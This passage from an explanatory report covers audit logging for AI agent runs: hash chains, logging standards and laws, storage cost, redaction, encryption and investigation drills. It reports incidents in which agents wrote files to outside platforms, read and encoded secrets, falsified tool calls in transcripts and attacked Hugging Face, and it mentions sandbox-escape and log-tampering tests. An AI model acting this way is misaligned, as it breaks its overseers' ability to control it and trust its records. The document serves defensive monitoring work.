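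The network record should come from a firewall or proxy that the harness does not control. On 26 May, some of OpenAI's agents used the web through a central cache. OpenAI's timeline lists eight events in their activity between 19:50 and 21:08, and OpenAI attributes several of them to requests through the cache. One of the eight events, at 20:04, is the first known case of agents writing a file to an outside platform.

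But a proxy's log covers only the traffic that passes through it, and that same evening other agents reached the internet through Artifactory. So the operator also needs flow logs at the network's edge, where traffic from every internal service leaves. OpenAI is now introducing the same basic monitoring of identity, network and control-plane activity across its research environments, and adding more sensors on the machines. This would cover several of the fields most likely to be missing from a transcript.

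### Showing later changes with a hash chain

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the data produces a different hash. In a hash chain, the log service calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

**h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))**

Here *e(i)* is entry *i*, *H* is the hash function, and the chain starts from a fixed value, *h(0)*. Suppose somebody changes the second entry in the log below so that it shows 4 rows instead of 40. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

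| Entry | Event | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 8841 connects to the database | a4f1 | a4f1 |
| 2 | It reads 40 rows | 90c7 | 3be2 |
| 3 | It disconnects | d215 | 7a08 |

Anyone who recalculates the chain will get a different hash for entry 2 and for every entry after it. But an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can also replace the later hashes, so the altered chain will look correct. To prevent this, the operator regularly copies the latest hash to a place that the log's administrators don't control, such as another company's storage.

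If 1,000 agents each take 5,000 actions a day and the log has one entry per action, it gains about 3,500 entries a minute. If the operator copies the hash every minute, roughly that many entries could be changed unnoticed. The operator should also copy the number of entries, because deleting the newest ones leaves a shorter chain that is still valid.

Keeping a separate hash chain for each run is often easier, because runs then don't have to wait for each other to write. Someone could delete a run's whole chain without breaking any other, so the log service should also record each run's latest hash in a central chain.

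Some systems arrange the hashes in a tree, which lets an outsider check a single entry without seeing the rest. In a log of five million entries, the check requires at most 23 other hashes. An operator could then give an affected company the entries about its own systems, and evidence that they were in the original log, without revealing other victims' data.

A hash chain can show that an entry has changed since the log service wrote it, but not that the entry was true. A chain would have preserved the falsified tool calls in the July transcripts. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged, or a false entry that the operator itself wrote. Responders still have to compare the log with independent records, even if every chain is valid.

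### What current standards and laws require

Several standards and laws cover parts of the minimum record. The table lists what each one leaves out or leaves the operator to decide.

| Instrument | Status | Gaps compared with the minimum record |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI | In development, with no official release by 21 August 2026 | Person responsible, credential, approvals and independent network record; full tool calls and results are optional |
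| Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework | Published and voluntary | The operator decides where to record parent runs and approvals |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft in June 2026 | Its general list of what an entry can contain does not name the parent run, model version, credential or approvals |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Names no specific fields for most systems |
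| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Apply from the same dates | Set how long to keep logs, not what each entry contains |
| NIST's security controls, SP 800-53 | In force for US federal systems | Parent run, model version, full tool results and approvals |
| NIST's project on agent identity | Concept paper, February 2026 | Sets no required fields |
| IETF identity standards and drafts | Some published, others still drafts | Tool results, data read or changed, and network activity |

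OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that many companies use to record what their software does. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to details such as the agent's ID and version, the model requested and the conversation ID. An agent ID may refer to a configured assistant that performs thousands of tasks, so the conversation ID usually comes closer to identifying a single run. However, developers have to record the conversation ID only when it is available.

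OpenTelemetry's conventions make message content, including tool calls and results, optional because the project considers it likely to contain sensitive information. That default is sensible for measuring speed and cost, but message content is the most useful field for incident response, so the operator has to turn it on and protect the data collected.

Many companies also save money by keeping only a sample of their OpenTelemetry records, and OpenTelemetry's conventions list the fields that help them choose which records to keep. Sampling works well for finding slow software but badly for investigating rare incidents. If an operator keeps a random 10% of its runs and one run exceeds its network limits, there is a 90% chance that the operator has no record of that run.

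Field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its conventions for generative AI to their own repository in June 2026 so that they could develop separately. OpenTelemetry also advises existing tools to keep using their current version of the conventions by default. Two tools at one company may therefore record the same detail under different names, and responders who search for only one name will miss entries from the other tool.

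AWS, Splunk and other companies launched the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework in 2022 to give security products a common format for events. It has fields for the time, the account or program that acted, the systems involved and the outcome, so it suits firewall, login and cloud logs. OpenTelemetry suits the harness's logs, and an operator can use both formats as long as the logs in each format contain the run's ID.

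ISO/IEC 24970 is a standard for logs from all kinds of AI systems. According to Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, it had reached its final draft by June 2026, and a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment. DIN, the German standards body, lists the planned edition as 2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*.

ISO/IEC's 2025 draft bases the choice of what to log mainly on risk. An entry can include a time, a source, a type of event, a severity level and the data itself. The draft also lists communication between an AI system and its components as a possible source of information, which would cover tool calls. Under the draft, developers must justify how accurate their timestamps are and, where possible, should keep entries in the order events happened, which is useful for responders.

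The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help identify risks and monitor the system, but the law gives no specific guidance on what data to record (*Record keeping*).

The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For these systems, the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* presents similar fields as the minimum for high-risk systems in general, but Article 12 requires such fields only for remote biometric identification.

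Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use these systems.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the law's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

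Even after those dates, Article 12 would probably not cover agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Research tests are not on the list of high-risk uses, and the Act's research exemption might also apply. An operator that logs only what the Act requires could therefore have no useful record of this kind of incident.

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that US federal agencies must use, requires audit records to show the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and the identities involved. These fields cover about half the minimum record. SP 800-53 also requires agencies to protect their logs from unauthorised changes. In February 2026, NIST proposed a project on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, which would consider how to link an agent's actions to its identity.

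RFC 8693, a 2020 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a way for one token to identify both a program and the person it acts for. Other IETF work would carry these details through a chain of services, and several drafts apply the idea to AI agents. Drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them, so building a permanent log format around one would be risky. The operator can safely record both identities now.

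### Cost, privacy and secrets

The minimum record is cheap to store. Suppose 1,000 agents each take 5,000 actions a day and each action produces 4 KB of logs:

**1,000 × 5,000 × 4 KB = 20 GB a day**

A year of these logs would take up 7.3 terabytes. At a typical cloud storage price of two cents per gigabyte a month, keeping them would cost about $150 a month. Making them searchable costs more, about $14,600 a year if a security product charges $2 to process each gigabyte.

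The total depends heavily on what the agents read. Four kilobytes is about 700 words, so a long web page or source-code file could easily exceed it. If the average action produced 100 KB, the same agents would generate 500 GB a day. The log service can save a lot of space by storing each distinct result once and recording only its fingerprint when it recurs.

The operator can also keep some fields quickly searchable for longer than others. The run, time, credential and destination might take half a kilobyte per action, or 2.5 GB a day for these 1,000 agents, so the operator can keep a year of them searchable in less than a terabyte. After 30 days, it can move the full tool calls and results to cheaper storage that takes longer to search.

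Two of the 2026 incidents suggest keeping both parts for at least a year. Agents wrote their first known file to OpenAI's Artifactory on 20 April, 90 days before the alert on 19 July, so keeping logs for 90 days would barely have been enough. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. An operator that kept logs for only the six months required by the EU AI Act could have deleted them by then.

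After an incident, the operator should suspend automatic deletion. A new EU regulation also lets the AI Office order developers under its supervision to keep any data the office needs to check their compliance with the AI Act.

Full logs are a security risk because they contain a copy of whatever the agent read, including passwords and customer records. Somebody who broke into the log service could take it all without entering the original systems. The logs also contain employees' requests to the agent, which may be private or commercially sensitive.

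Redaction can reduce the risk of logging passwords and keys. Before storing an entry, the log service replaces each password or key it recognises with a fingerprint computed with a secret that only the service and responders hold. The same password always produces the same fingerprint, so responders can find every entry that contained it without seeing it. An ordinary hash is less safe because anyone who can read the log could hash common passwords and look for matches.

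Redaction works only when the software recognises the secret, so it would have missed many of the secrets that the July agents encoded. An aggressive filter, however, removes evidence that responders need.

Encryption is therefore a better main protection than redaction, which can be used in addition. The operator can leave the short fields readable to on-call staff and encrypt the full tool calls and results with keys that a separate team holds. Opening the encrypted records could require approval from two people, and the system should log each access. Waiting for approval might delay responders by a few minutes at night, so the operator needs to make sure that someone who can approve access is always available.

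Encryption also helps when the operator has to delete personal data. Removing an entry would break the hash chain, but if the chain covers the encrypted entries, the operator can destroy the key instead. Nobody can then read the entry, and the chain remains valid. This works best with a separate key for each run or customer, because destroying a single key for the whole log would make every entry unreadable.

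### Rehearsing an investigation from the logs alone

An operator can't be sure its logs are good enough until somebody has tried to use them. In a readiness drill, one team stages an agent run on an isolated network, writes down everything that happened, and then deletes the containers. A second team gets only the logs and no help from the first team, and has half a day to work out what the agent did.

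The staged run does not need a dangerous model. A script can make harmless tool calls and use decoy credentials, which gives the first team an exact list of answers. It should include events that test different parts of the record:

| Staged event | What responders should find | A likely reason for missing it |
|---|---|---|
| A subagent copies a file after its parent run has ended | The subagent and the run that started it | No parent IDs |
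| Two runs use the same decoy key | Which run used the key each time | The service logs the key but not the run |
| A script opens 200 files | All 200 names | Read logging is off |
| A tool returns a false result | A mismatch with the database's log | Nobody compared the transcript with another source |
| Staff change one old entry in a copy of the log | The place where the hash chain breaks | Nobody checked the chain |
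| The firewall stops logging for ten minutes | The gap, reported as unknown | No alert for missing entries |

Afterwards, the teams compare the reconstruction with the list. They should count false findings as well as missed events, since a team that guesses freely may find everything and also report break-ins that never happened. The first team then searches the logs for each missed event. If the evidence is there, the responders need better search tools or more practice. If not, the operator has found a field it needs to start recording.

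A perfect drill score is encouraging but does not prove that the logs are complete. Responders who find all 20 staged events could still miss up to about 14% of similar events (at 95% confidence). The operator should therefore repeat the drill with different events, including some based on recent incidents at other companies.

One drill is also not enough, because systems change. OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes over days or weeks can accidentally open a security gap, and it is adding automated tests that regularly check whether its controls work. An operator can test its logs in a similar way by running a short script before each launch. The script makes one known request, and the launch goes ahead only if all ten fields arrive in the log.

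Anthropic asks its partners to verify the sandbox's configuration before every cyber evaluation. It also asks them, before starting a set of runs, to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access. During that exercise, partners could also check whether the model can change its own log by asking it to try.

Responders should time how long they take to identify the run behind an alert, because they need to know which run to stop. On 19 July, a team that took three hours would have been too late to stop OpenAI's agents from reading the 956 secrets.
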